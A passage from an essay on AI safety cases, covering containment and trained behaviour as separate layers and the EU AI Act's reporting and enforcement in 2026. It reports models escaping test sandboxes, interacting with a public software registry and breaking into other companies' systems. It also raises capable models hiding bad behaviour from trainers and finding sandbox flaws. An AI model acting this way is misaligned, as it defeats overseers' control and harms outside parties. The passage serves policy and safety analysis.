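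Supporters can reply that every safety argument simplifies the world, and that a proof at least requires the simplifications to be written down. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, call a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is true enough for the decision at hand. By this standard, a network map used to decide whether to run an agent that may try to get out can omit the length of the cables but not the log viewer.

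The sceptics are right about broad claims of harmlessness, at least for now. Their objection is much weaker against narrow claims about connections and permissions, because engineers can compare the world model with the running system every day. A developer who can prove such a claim should do so and use the time saved to check the assumptions.

Others would combine structure with trained behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby, cited by Goemans and colleagues, favour using simpler systems to oversee and protect the functions that AI performs. The simpler system prevents outcomes that a rule can define, and the model's training has to handle the rest. An agent that answers customers' emails might be unable to issue refunds above 100 euros whatever it outputs, while only its training keeps it from being rude or giving bad advice.

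Relying on both training and structure is the most practical position for agents that do open-ended work, but both can fail from a common cause. They often fail for different reasons, since a misconfigured firewall doesn't make a model reckless. However, a more capable model may be better both at hiding bad behaviour from its trainers and at finding flaws in its sandbox. A safety case can count training and structure as separate layers only if it explains why one event would be unlikely to defeat both.

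### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the loss of control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories agree to report, for each such model, why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to a requirement for a safety case with an expiry rule, although developers don't have to use any particular notation.

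*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. The European Commission told Soares that the EU AI Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry.

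The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The office would learn very little from a plain yes, but a developer that had written out its scope, assumptions and evidence could give an answer the office could check.

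OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Euronews reported that the office found them insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

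Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and many of its rules apply to products on the market. The models that broke into other companies' systems were still being tested or were running in internal evaluations. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission agrees, a developer's safety case for its test sandbox could matter as much legally as its safety case for the finished product.
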